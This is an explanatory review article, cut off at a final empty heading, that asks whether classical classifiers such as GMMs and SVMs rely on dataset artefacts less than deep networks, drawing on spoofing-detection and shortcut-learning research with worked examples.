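# Do Classical Classifiers Rely Less on Dataset Artefacts than Deep Networks?

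## Dataset artefacts, and the classifiers being compared

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. A dataset artefact is a feature that correlates with the class label only because of how people made the dataset. Researchers disagree over whether older "shallow" classifiers, such as support vector machines and Gaussian mixture models, depend on artefacts less than deep neural networks do.

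Much of the evidence comes from research on detecting fake speech. Spoofing detectors distinguish genuine speech from replayed or synthetic speech, and most research on them uses the public ASVspoof challenge datasets. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, found that some genuine recordings in the 2017 dataset begin with more than ten milliseconds of pure digital silence, while none of the spoofed recordings they inspected do. This silence has nothing to do with whether a live human is speaking, but a detector that responds to it can still score well on the dataset. A forger could fool such a detector by adding a little silence to the start of a fake recording.

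A classifier that relies on dataset artefacts is usually compared to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst put large blinders on the horse and reported in *Clever Hans* that 89% of its answers were correct when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. Questioners unknowingly jerked their heads slightly upward when the count was right, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw this.

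### Artefacts, shortcuts and interventions

A dataset can contain many artefacts that no classifier uses. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses an artefact and fails once the artefact no longer matches the label. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance. An ordinary test set could not have exposed this, because researchers usually make one by splitting a single collection at random, which leaves the artefact in both parts. Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of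 a convolutional network would have prevented it from taking this shortcut, so even two neural networks can differ in which artefacts they can use.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) separates misleading correlations that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the pictures of waterbirds, from those that exist in the world, such as water behind waterbirds. A classifier can use either as a shortcut, but only the first kind is an artefact in the strict sense. The literature on fake speech, including *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021), also uses "artefact" for the traces that a speech synthesiser leaves in its output, which a detector ought to find.

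Reliance is the extent to which a trained classifier's decisions depend on an artefact. Experimenters cannot observe it directly in a large model, so they measure sensitivity, the change in scores or errors when they alter the artefact. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" by a measurement of this kind. It swaps the values of one variable between examples, so that the variable carries no information, and divides the model's expected loss after the swap by its expected loss before. A ratio of 1 means the loss did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

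A variable can be changed on its own when it is a column in a table, but changing an artefact in a recording usually changes something else as well. Suppose a network takes in exactly four seconds of sound, and an experimenter adds one second of silence to the start of a four-second recording. The network no longer receives the last second of speech, and its score may change for that reason alone. Sensitivity can also understate reliance, because a classifier that can use either of two artefacts may barely change its score when one is removed. Sensitivity is therefore evidence of reliance, but not the same as reliance.

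An intervention is a controlled change, such as adding noise, cutting silence or compressing the file, that holds everything else fixed. A test-time intervention changes only the test data, so it tests the rule that the trained classifier already uses. In a training-time intervention, the experimenter changes the training data and retrains the classifier from scratch. This tests which patterns the learning procedure will pick up when they are present in the data.

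A classifier can also fail on new data without having taken any shortcut. If every test recording, genuine or spoofed, has passed through a telephone line that removes detail, almost every detector will get worse. That doesn't show that the detectors learned the wrong features. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, call this domain shift. They distinguish it from a shortcut failure, where a cue that separated the classes in training only by accident of the dataset stops doing so. They also state this distinction in formal causal terms.

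Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, deliberately produce both kinds of failure. They imitate domain shift by adding noise, for example, to both classes in the test data and neither in the training data, or the reverse. They plant an artefact by adding it to one class only. In the intensified configuration, the same class has the noise in training and test, so a classifier that relies on noise looks better than it is. In the inverted configuration, one class has the noise in training and the other has it in test, so the same classifier mistakes each class for the other.

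The distinction also matters in practice outside speech. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) make a similar one for image datasets, between features that occur only in training or only in test and features that occur in both but go with different labels in each. Most of the methods they tested for coping with changed data beat ordinary training on at most one of these two problems. A drop in a detector's accuracy on a new dataset does not by itself show whether the cause was a lost artefact or a bad telephone line.

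### How each classifier reaches a score

A spoofing detector gives each recording a score and compares it with a threshold. A higher score means the recording is more likely to be genuine. The detector's front end turns the sound into features, and its back end turns those features into the score. A shallow classifier has no learned hidden layers and usually works on hand-designed features. A deep classifier learns several layers of features from the data.

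Take the Gaussian mixture model (GMM) of Chettri and colleagues. Its front end cuts the recording into short frames and describes each frame by 60 cepstral coefficients, numbers that summarise how the energy spreads over the frequencies. A GMM represents the density of such frames as a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters, 512 of them in this detector. Training fits one mixture to the frames of genuine speech and another to the frames of spoofed speech. For a recording X with T frames, the score is the log-likelihood ratio averaged over frames:

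Λ(X) = (1/T) · Σₜ [ log p(xₜ | genuine) − log p(xₜ | spoofed) ]

Each frame contributes its own term, regardless of order. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Path GMM-ResNet and GMM-SENet for ASV Spoofing Detection*, consider this a weakness because the model ignores the relationships between neighbouring frames. The formula also shows how an artefact can affect the score. Suppose a recording has 190 speech frames that each score −0.2, slightly towards "spoofed", and 10 frames of digital silence. If silence occurred only in the genuine training data, the spoofed mixture gives it almost no probability, and the term for a silent frame might be +20. The average is then (190 × −0.2 + 10 × 20) / 200 = +0.81, so the silent frames, only 5% of the recording, shift the result to "genuine".

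A support vector machine (SVM) needs an input of fixed length, and recordings vary in length. The i-vector gets round this by summarising a whole recording in one short list of numbers. *Robust Acoustic Scene Classification in the Presence of Active Foreground Speech* (2021) describes the construction. A background GMM, trained on a wide variety of audio, serves as the point of reference, and its cluster means, laid end to end, form one long vector m. The corresponding vector s for a single recording is approximately

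s = m + Tw

where the matrix T (not the frame count above) spans the main ways in which recordings differ, and w is the i-vector. It holds the coordinates of the recording's deviation from the background.

For each cluster, the calculation starts from two sums described in *Supervector Compression Strategies to Speed up I-Vector System Development* (2018). The first adds up the share of each frame that belongs to the cluster, and the second adds up the frames' features, weighted by those shares. According to *Contrastive Predictive Coding Based Feature for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019), one matrix covers both variation between speakers and variation between channels. Traces of the recording equipment can therefore pass into the summary along with the voice.

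The linear SVM of Chettri and colleagues takes i-vectors of 100 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant:

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b

The flat surface where f(x) = 0 separates the classes. Many such surfaces may separate the training examples, and the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, a gap of width 2/‖a‖ with f(x) = 1 on one edge and f(x) = −1 on the other. Examples inside the gap or on the wrong side incur a penalty. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that in any linear model a feature has the same importance for every input. The weights show this importance, but they are less informative with i-vectors, whose coordinates have no plain acoustic meaning. Chettri and colleagues also test a simpler back end that uses the same i-vectors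 and compares the angles between a recording's i-vector and the average i-vector of each class.

A convolutional network starts from a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. It slides filters, which are small grids of weights, over this picture. At each position, it multiplies a filter's weights by the values underneath, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, which produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs. Later layers run filters over these maps to detect larger and more complicated patterns, and a final layer produces the score. The filters are learned rather than designed by hand. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce errors on the labels, so any pattern that helps separate the classes can shape a filter, whether it is a quirk of synthetic speech or a blank strip at the left edge of the spectrogram.

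### The equal error rate

A detector's false acceptance rate is the share of spoofed recordings that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine recordings that it rejects. Raising the threshold for acceptance lowers the first rate and raises the second. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

Suppose five genuine recordings score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five spoofed ones score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.45 the detector rejects one genuine recording in five and accepts one spoofed recording in five, so the EER is 20%. The EER compares rates, so the two classes can differ in size. The GMM of Chettri and colleagues wrongly rejected 179 of 1,298 genuine test recordings and wrongly accepted 1,656 of 12,008 spoofed ones, about 13.8% of each.

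If we swap the two lists, so that the spoofed recordings have the high scores, the detector rejects four in five genuine recordings and accepts four in five spoofed ones at the same threshold, and the EER is 80%. Random scores would give about 50%. An EER well above that means that the detector separates the classes but labels them the wrong way round, which Sahidullah and colleagues describe as label flipping. We would expect this when a classifier relies on a planted artefact that marks one class in training and the other in test.

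The threshold for the EER is set after the scores are known, so an intervention that raises every score by the same amount leaves the EER unchanged. A detector in use has a threshold fixed beforehand, so the same intervention would make it let more fakes through. To imitate that situation, Chettri and colleagues keep the threshold from the unaltered data when they intervene.

### Four differences in one comparison

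Most experiments that compare classical and deep classifiers change at least four things together: the front end, the back end, the number of parameters and the training recipe. The two detectors of Sahidullah and colleagues differ in all four. One is a GMM on cepstral coefficients. The other is AASIST, a network that learns its filters from the raw waveform and uses a graph to relate stretches of time to bands of frequency. It was trained with RawBoost, an augmentation method that randomly distorts the recordings. Sahidullah and colleagues had a good reason to pick such different detectors, since they wanted to show that their method works on any classifier, but comparing the two does not isolate the effect of depth.

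Published error rates indicate how much each part can matter. Jung and colleagues collected results on the ASVspoof 2019 dataset of synthetic and converted speech, including the following.

| Front end | Back end | Parameters | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepstral coefficients | GMM | not listed | 3.50% |
| Cepstral coefficients | LCNN-LSTM (convolutional and recurrent) | 276,000 | 1.92% |
| Cepstral coefficients | PC-DARTS (design found by automated search) | 7,510,000 | 4.96% |
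| Raw waveform | Raw PC-DARTS | 24,480,000 | 1.77% |
| Raw waveform | AASIST | 297,000 | 0.83% |
| Raw waveform | AASIST-L | 85,000 | 0.99% |

These figures from 2021 measure accuracy, not reliance on artefacts. Still, on the same type of features, one network beats the GMM and another, with 7.5 million parameters, does worse. Chance also affects the results. When Jung and colleagues retrained one earlier network with different random seeds, its EER ranged from 1.19% to 2.06%.

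Deeper classifiers do not always have more parameters either. If each cluster in the GMM of Chettri and colleagues has one mean and one variance per feature, plus a weight, the two mixtures together have about 124,000 parameters, more than AASIST-L. Their SVM has only 101, but it takes its input from an i-vector extractor. With a background model of 512 clusters and 60 features, the extractor's matrix T alone would have about three million entries. These are learned without class labels, which may matter more for artefacts than how many there are, because an artefact is useful only if it helps predict the labels.

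The front end limits what any back end can exploit. Chettri and colleagues give cepstral features to their shallow detectors and spectrograms to their convolutional networks, so if only the networks reacted to some artefact, the reason might be that the cepstral features had discarded it. Augmentation also confounds the comparison, because adding random noise to both classes weakens the link between noise and label for any classifier trained on the result, deep or shallow.

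Newer systems make it easier to vary the parts separately. Lei and colleagues kept two GMMs as a front end and put a deep network behind them, which cut the EER by 76% relative to the plain GMM on synthetic and converted speech. *SpAArSIST* (2026) uses AASIST only as a back end, on top of a separately pretrained speech encoder. Rubio and colleagues pair a pretrained encoder, XLS-R-300M, with a graph network and compare five training configurations that differ in augmentation and in whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned. All five are deep, so depth can't explain any difference in sensitivity among them.

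There are three main views on which classifiers depend more on artefacts. The first is that deep networks do, because they learn their own features and can fit cues that no designer would have thought to include. The second is that shallow classifiers do, because fixed features and a simple scoring rule leave them little to use besides artefacts when the real difference between the classes is subtle. The third is that the data and the features matter more than the classifier, and that an artefact that separates the classes well enough will affect any classifier whose input features preserve it.

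## The case that deep networks depend more on artefacts

Lones (2021) warns in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for academic researchers, that "more complex models have more capacity to overfit spurious correlations" and considers this a particular problem for deep learning. Spurious correlations, which include artefacts, are links between a feature and the label that have nothing to do with the task. Lones adds that any model can pick them up.

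A deep network usually takes raw or nearly raw data as input, so it can use details that hand-designed features would discard. It has enough parameters to fit almost any cue in the training data, and its training tends to favour cues that are easy to extract, even over cues that predict the label better. A shallow classifier on hand-designed features has fewer cues available and less capacity to fit them.

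### Raw input and capacity

Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. An engineer designing features to describe lung tissue would probably not have included a feature for metal tokens.

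Capacity matters because an artefact may occur in only a few training examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few examples a network needs to learn one. They trained a network after adding a fixed pattern to some training images of one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a tenth. When the pattern was strong random noise, one to three altered images in a training set of 50,000 or more were enough to raise this share significantly. In a test with natural photographs, where the cue was a setting such as autumn or grass, ten photographs (less than 0.02% of the training set) significantly changed the network's predictions in five of nine trials.

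These results show that deep networks can pick up artefacts from very little data, but they do not show that shallow classifiers cannot. Yang and colleagues trained only networks, and they used linear regression for their mathematical analysis. The linear model makes the same abrupt jump once a few examples carry the pattern, if the pattern is strong relative to the noise. Capacity also does not determine which cue a network uses when several would work.

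### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied how networks come to use one feature over another. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. In a photograph of a bird, the background may predict the species less reliably than the bird does but be more available because it fills far more of the picture.

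Their main experiment uses artificial data in which they control both properties. Every example belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has two hidden numbers, a core feature c and a second feature s that plays the part of an artefact. Each number comes from a bell curve with variance 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The sign of the number then matches the class with probability

ρ = ½ · [1 + erf(μ/√2)]

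where erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. This probability is the feature's predictivity. A μ of 1.28 gives 90%, and a μ of 0.84 gives 80%.

The model never receives c and s themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α·c·u + β·s·v

where u and v are random directions of length 1, and the amplitudes α and β set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. A larger amplitude makes a feature more available. In other runs, Hermann and colleagues made the core feature less available by passing it through several random nonlinear layers, so that a model had to undo more steps to recover it.

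To find out what a trained model uses, they gave it a grid of 900 evenly spaced combinations of c and s and compared its decisions with the sign of each. The score is +1 for a model that follows only the artefact, −1 for one that follows only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. Some use of the artefact is reasonable because it helps predict the label. They therefore subtracted the score of the statistically optimal classifier and called the remainder the shortcut bias.

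The core feature always had a predictivity of 90%. When the artefact was equally predictive but had a larger amplitude, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. When the amplitude was large enough, they relied on the artefact more than on the core feature, even if the artefact was less predictive. One network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias also grew with the number of layers in a test where the artefact had 64 times the core feature's amplitude and a predictivity of 85%.

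Hermann and colleagues then compared linear networks with nonlinear ones that had the same layers, starting weights and data. The linear networks had little bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a clear bias. Only the nonlinear function in the hidden units differed, so this comparison is much cleaner than one between a GMM and AASIST.

The effect also appeared with images. In one test, the colours of a circle and a square encoded the two features. ResNet-18, an image network, relied too much on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even if the square was more predictive. With photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour reduced this overreliance.

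### A worked example

Suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 90% and an amplitude of 1, while the artefact has a predictivity of 80% and an amplitude of 2. For simplicity, let the noise in the two features be independent, and let the model receive two inputs, c and 2s. The best possible classifier weights the hidden numbers by their values of μ:

score = 1.28·c + 0.84·s = 1.28·(c) + 0.42·(2s)

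It halves the weight on the artefact's input, which cancels the larger amplitude.

Now train a linear model by gradient descent on squared error, starting with both weights at zero. The first step moves each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the input. That average is 1.28 for the core feature and 2 × 0.84 = 1.68 for the artefact, so the score becomes proportional to

1.28·(c) + 1.68·(2s) = 1.28·c + 3.36·s

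For an example with c = +1 and s = −1, the best classifier outputs +0.44, so it follows the core feature. The model after one step outputs −2.08, so it follows the artefact. The two models' accuracy differs little on data like the training data, but differs greatly when the artefact points to the wrong class.

| Classifier | Accuracy, artefact as in training | Accuracy, artefact reversed |
|---|---|---|
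| Core feature only | 90% | 90% |
| Best combination | 94% | 73% |
| Linear model after one step | 89% | 37% |

If training continues on enough data, the linear model reaches the best combination, and the artefact loses the advantage of its larger amplitude. Some of that advantage can remain in a nonlinear network.

### The neural tangent kernel

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, which makes the network much easier to analyse. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns across the inputs that training fits independently of one another, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue λ. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), the error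 along one pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt) under squared error, where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. At ηt = 1, a pattern with λ = 4 has 2% of its error left, and one with λ = 1 has 37%.

For wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues calculate how much the learned function changes when they rescale each feature. In a linear network, both features have equal influence by this measure, whatever their amplitudes. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the artefact has more influence when

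(β · μ of the artefact)² > (α · μ of the core feature)²

In the worked example, the left side is 1.68² = 2.82 and the right side is 1.28² = 1.64, so the artefact has more influence. The two features would have equal influence if the artefact's amplitude were 1.28/0.84, or about 1.5, times that of the core feature. At a ratio of 1.2, the core feature would have more influence.

The experiments are better evidence for the contrast than the theorem is. The proof assumes that the examples of each class cluster tightly, and it replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Under these assumptions the linear kernel has only one eigenfunction, so the rescaling multiplies the whole function by a constant without changing its shape. But that function weights each input by amplitude times μ, just as the linear model did after one step of training. A linear network can therefore count as unbiased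 in the theorem and still follow the artefact when the two features conflict.

### When linear models fail in the same way

Other work has found linear models that depend heavily on an artefact. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes one trained on 1,000 examples, in which the artefact was scaled up by a factor of 10 and a core feature predicted the label perfectly. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model's test accuracy was still below 50%, worse than guessing.

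The loss function explains this. Hermann and colleagues used squared error, whereas this model used the logistic loss, which pushes a linear model towards the widest possible margin when the classes are separable. A feature with ten times the amplitude needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin, so the model can use the artefact with smaller weights. A support vector machine maximises the margin by design, so the same reasoning applies to it.

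Lim and colleagues find that linear networks can favour an artefact under squared error too, if most training examples carry it. They model the data as clusters. When the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the trained network's weight in the direction of a cluster has size

w = π·m / (σ² + π·m²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1, and compare a cluster with 47.5% of the data, where the artefact matches the label, with one that has 2.5%, where it does not. If σ² = 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.02. If σ² = 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.96. Assuming tight clusters, as Hermann and colleagues do, thus hides most of the imbalance, and Lim and colleagues point out that real data are not tightly clustered. They also show that the imbalance can survive a penalty on large outputs,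 so wide margins are not the only cause.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that plain linear regression learns no spurious correlation on average, provided that the label depends linearly on the core feature and there are enough examples. With a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, it does learn one. Under their assumptions, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where a stronger penalty increases the spurious correlation. A researcher who tunes the penalty in the usual way would therefore make the model depend more on the artefact.

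Bombari and Mondelli also study random-feature models, which pass the input through a fixed random nonlinear layer and train only the final weights. With far more random features than training examples, such a model behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even if nobody has added one. The size of this penalty depends on how nonlinear the layer is, but not on the number of features. In one simulation, a common nonlinear function (tanh) gave a penalty of about 0.05 and a clear spurious correlation, while a nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005 and almost no spurious correlation. This supports the finding of Hermann and colleagues that nonlinearity matters, but it also means a regularised linear classifier can behave just like a large nonlinear one.

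### Parameters or depth

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested whether larger models perform worse on images where a misleading feature suggests the wrong label. They divided images into groups by label and misleading feature, such as waterbirds on land, and recorded the highest error rate of any group, called the worst-group error. On celebrity photographs, in which hair colour correlates with gender, they varied the width of a small network, ResNet10, from 1 to 96. Worst-group error was 25.6% at width 1 and above 60% in networks wide enough to fit every training example.

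The experiment on bird photographs used logistic regression and trained no deep network. A fixed, pretrained network turned each image into features, a random layer expanded these into as many as 10,000 random features, and logistic regression classified the result. Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6%, with 90 random features. It was at least 42.4% in models with enough random features to fit every training example.

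Sagawa and colleagues did not vary depth in either experiment. In the bird experiment, they trained only a linear classifier behind a pretrained front end, so the classifier that got worse was shallow. These experiments therefore point to the number of parameters rather than depth.

They attribute this to large models' ability to memorise exceptions. Suppose an artefact predicts the label correctly in all but 300 of 3,000 training examples. A model that follows the artefact has to memorise only those 300. If the core feature gives the wrong answer for 16% of examples, a model that follows it has to memorise about 480. A large model can do either, but training favours the solution with less to memorise because it has smaller weights. A small model cannot memorise 300 exceptions, so if they count heavily in training, it has to use the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this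 for a linear classifier with the widest margin, although the proof allows at most one exception per 2,001 examples.

This harm from size appeared when training gave extra weight to the rare groups. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the width and depth of image and language networks under ordinary training and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group, and some did better. Yang and colleagues found that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare cues more easily. Ordinary training is probably the more relevant case for spoofing detectors, because someone who does not know about an artefact cannot give extra weight to the recordings that lack it.

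The composition of the training data can reverse the effect of model size. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by discarding most of the training images, larger models had lower worst-group error. On the celebrity photographs, this error fell to 15.1% with only 3.4% of the data.

The evidence that depth itself increases reliance on artefacts comes mainly from Hermann and colleagues' artificial data. Pham and colleagues' results on real images and text suggest the opposite, although a group can have a high error rate for reasons other than an artefact.

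### Linear in the features, but not in the sound

The main objection to applying these results to classical classifiers is that their front end is already nonlinear. In Hermann and colleagues' artificial task, linear and nonlinear models receive the same input. But a classical spoofing detector works on cepstral coefficients, and computing them involves taking logarithms and combining frequency bands. Even a linear SVM trained on these features is therefore nonlinear in the sound, and a GMM is also nonlinear in the features themselves.

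Hand-designed processing can also make an artefact easier for a classifier to use. Suppose the energy of speech frames ranges from 0.0001 to 1, and the software replaces zero energy with 10⁻¹² because zero has no logarithm. In the raw waveform, digital silence is a run of zeros that differs little from very quiet speech. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, speech lies between −4 and 0, and digital silence lies at −12.

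A defender of the view can reply that a hand-designed front end does not change during training. It may happen to amplify one artefact, but unlike a deep network's filters, it cannot adapt to detect another. It also permanently removes some cues. This argument is reasonable and would fit the higher sensitivity that Chettri and colleagues found in one convolutional network.

Fixed features do not always prevent reliance on artefacts, however. Hermann and colleagues also took a ResNet50 pretrained on a large collection of photographs, froze it and trained only a final layer on the bird images. This classifier still relied more on the background when the background was clearer, although the pretraining seemed to help. The frozen features were learned rather than designed by hand, and none of these experiments compares hand-designed features with raw input on the same artefact.

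## The case that shallow classifiers depend more on artefacts

A shallow classifier may depend on an artefact because it cannot represent the real difference between the classes. Artefacts are often simple, such as a run of zeros, a patch of colour or a particular word, whereas the real difference may take many steps to compute. A deep network can represent both, so it does not have to rely on the artefact.

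A bag-of-words classifier counts words and ignores their order, so it receives the same input for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". It can't learn to tell them apart, however much training data it has. But it can easily learn that the word "not" goes with a certain label, if the dataset happens to have that pattern.

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), researchers usually assume that an artefact is simpler than the cue a model is meant to learn. If so, the artefact is the first cue that most models learn and the only cue that a very limited model learns. The assumption holds when the task is to recognise shapes and the artefact is their colour, but fails when the task is to recognise colours and the artefact is shape.

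Shallow classifiers depend more on artefacts only if deep networks also use the complex cue when a simple one is present. The evidence on whether deep networks do this is mixed.

### Labelling sentence pairs from half the input

In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The task can't be done properly from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave only the hypothesis to fastText, a simple text classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a large dataset for this task. Always choosing the most common label would be right for 34.3%. On the two test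 sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, fastText was right 53.9% and 52.3% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The artefacts came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. Many contradicted the premise by adding a negation such as "nobody". They often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a reason or purpose, which also made it longer. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Datasets written by experts can have the same problem. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) found that fastText scored 62.6 on hypotheses about clinical notes, where guessing would score 33.3.

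These results show that the artefacts are simple enough for a shallow classifier to use, but not that it would use them more than a deep network, because the experimenters withheld the premise and left it no other option. Gururangan and colleagues also tested three neural networks that read both sentences. The best of them correctly labelled 93.4% of the SNLI examples that fastText had got right from the hypothesis alone, but only 72.7% of the others. The networks therefore probably used the artefacts too, although the second group may be harder for other reasons.

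A deep classifier can predict labels better than a shallow one when both see only the hypothesis. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) compared naive Bayes, a shallow classifier based on word counts, with BERT, a pretrained language network. On the SNLI evaluation set, naive Bayes scored 64% and BERT scored 72%.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied what networks do when a simple and a complex cue both predict the label, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. If all negative examples lie to the left of zero and all positive ones to the right, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five stretches along the line, it needs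 four. This measure differs from Hermann and colleagues' availability, which also depends on a feature's size.

Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on a dataset with 50 features, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. Separating the classes took one threshold on the first feature and four on each of the others. They then randomised some features in the test data to remove their information about the label. Randomising the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising all 49 complex features had no effect on their predictions. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

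They found the same with images that had a handwritten digit at the top and a vehicle at the bottom. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it saw only the vehicles.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when more complex cues are more reliable. In another dataset, a classifier could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple feature, but 100% using any one of the complex features. Networks with one or two hidden layers still relied only on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 94% to 95%. An extensive search over training settings did not change this.

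Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer has this bias on a simplified version of their data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) give a more general definition and proof for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

These findings support the idea that models favour simple cues over complex ones, but every model that Shah and colleagues tested was a neural network. The networks had enough capacity to learn the complex features and still relied on the simple one. A linear classifier would have used the same simple feature because it could not represent the others. Both kinds of model would fail if that feature were altered at test time.

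Shah and colleagues found that deep networks learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy when retrained without the simple feature. A linear classifier could not do this, because it can separate the classes only with a single linear boundary. This gives deep networks an advantage, but only after someone has found the artefact and removed it from the training data.

### How a wide margin can favour an artefact

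A shallow classifier can also rely on an artefact when it could use a better cue. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows this for the linear classifier with the widest margin, which a support vector machine is designed to find. In the paper's setting, a linear boundary on the core feature alone classifies every example correctly, and the artefact predicts the label less reliably.

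Suppose each example has a core feature c, whose sign always matches the label, and an artefact s, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. The classifier's score is w·c + v·s, which must be at least 1 for every positive training example and at most −1 for every negative one. Among the weights that satisfy these constraints, those with the smallest w² + v² give the widest margin. The two classes are symmetric, so we need to consider only the positive one.

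Suppose first that c = 1 in every positive example. Examples with a matching artefact require w + v ≥ 1, and examples without one require w − v ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w = 1 and v = 0, so the classifier does not use the artefact, however common it is.

Now suppose that some positive examples are harder, with c = 0.2, and that all of these happen to have the matching artefact. The conditions become

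0.2·w + v ≥ 1 and w − v ≥ 1

A classifier that used only the core feature would need w = 5, which gives a margin 2/5 = 0.4 wide. The smallest solution is w = 5/3 and v = 2/3, with a margin of about 1.11. The artefact helps classify the hard examples, so the classifier needs much less weight on the core feature.

| Positive example | c | s | Score from core feature only | Score with the widest margin |
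|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, in training | 0.2 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy, artefact does not match | 1 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hard, artefact reversed in test | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |

The classifier with the widest margin makes no errors on the training data, but it mislabels every positive example with c below 0.4 when the artefact indicates the wrong class.

Hard examples are likely to fall in the larger group because it has more examples. Nagarajan and colleagues found in image data that the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of training examples, and they suspect that larger samples contain more cases that are rare and difficult. In a test with handwritten digits, a fixed random layer first made the classes linearly separable. The stronger the link between the artefact and the label in the training data, the worse the widest-margin classifier did on test data with the link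 reversed.

Gradient descent causes a second problem, even if c = 1 in every positive example. If the artefact matches the label 90% of the time, the first training step moves v by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for every 1 it moves w. Later steps should undo this, but they become smaller as the errors shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the artefact's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the influence that remains at t = 1,000 does not halve until t = 1,000,000.

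To isolate this second problem, they copied the training images in which the artefact matched the label until these outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Neural networks trained on the enlarged set were more vulnerable to changes in the artefact. A support vector machine that allows no training errors would have found the same boundary as before, because the copies have the same positions as the originals, so in this respect it would be safer than a network.

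The wide-margin argument therefore shows that support vector machines have no general protection against artefacts, but not that they rely on artefacts more than deep networks do. Nagarajan and colleagues use the same geometry to explain failures in deep networks, including one that lost roughly 10% or more of its accuracy when coloured lines in the images stopped matching the classes.

### Weak models that find artefacts

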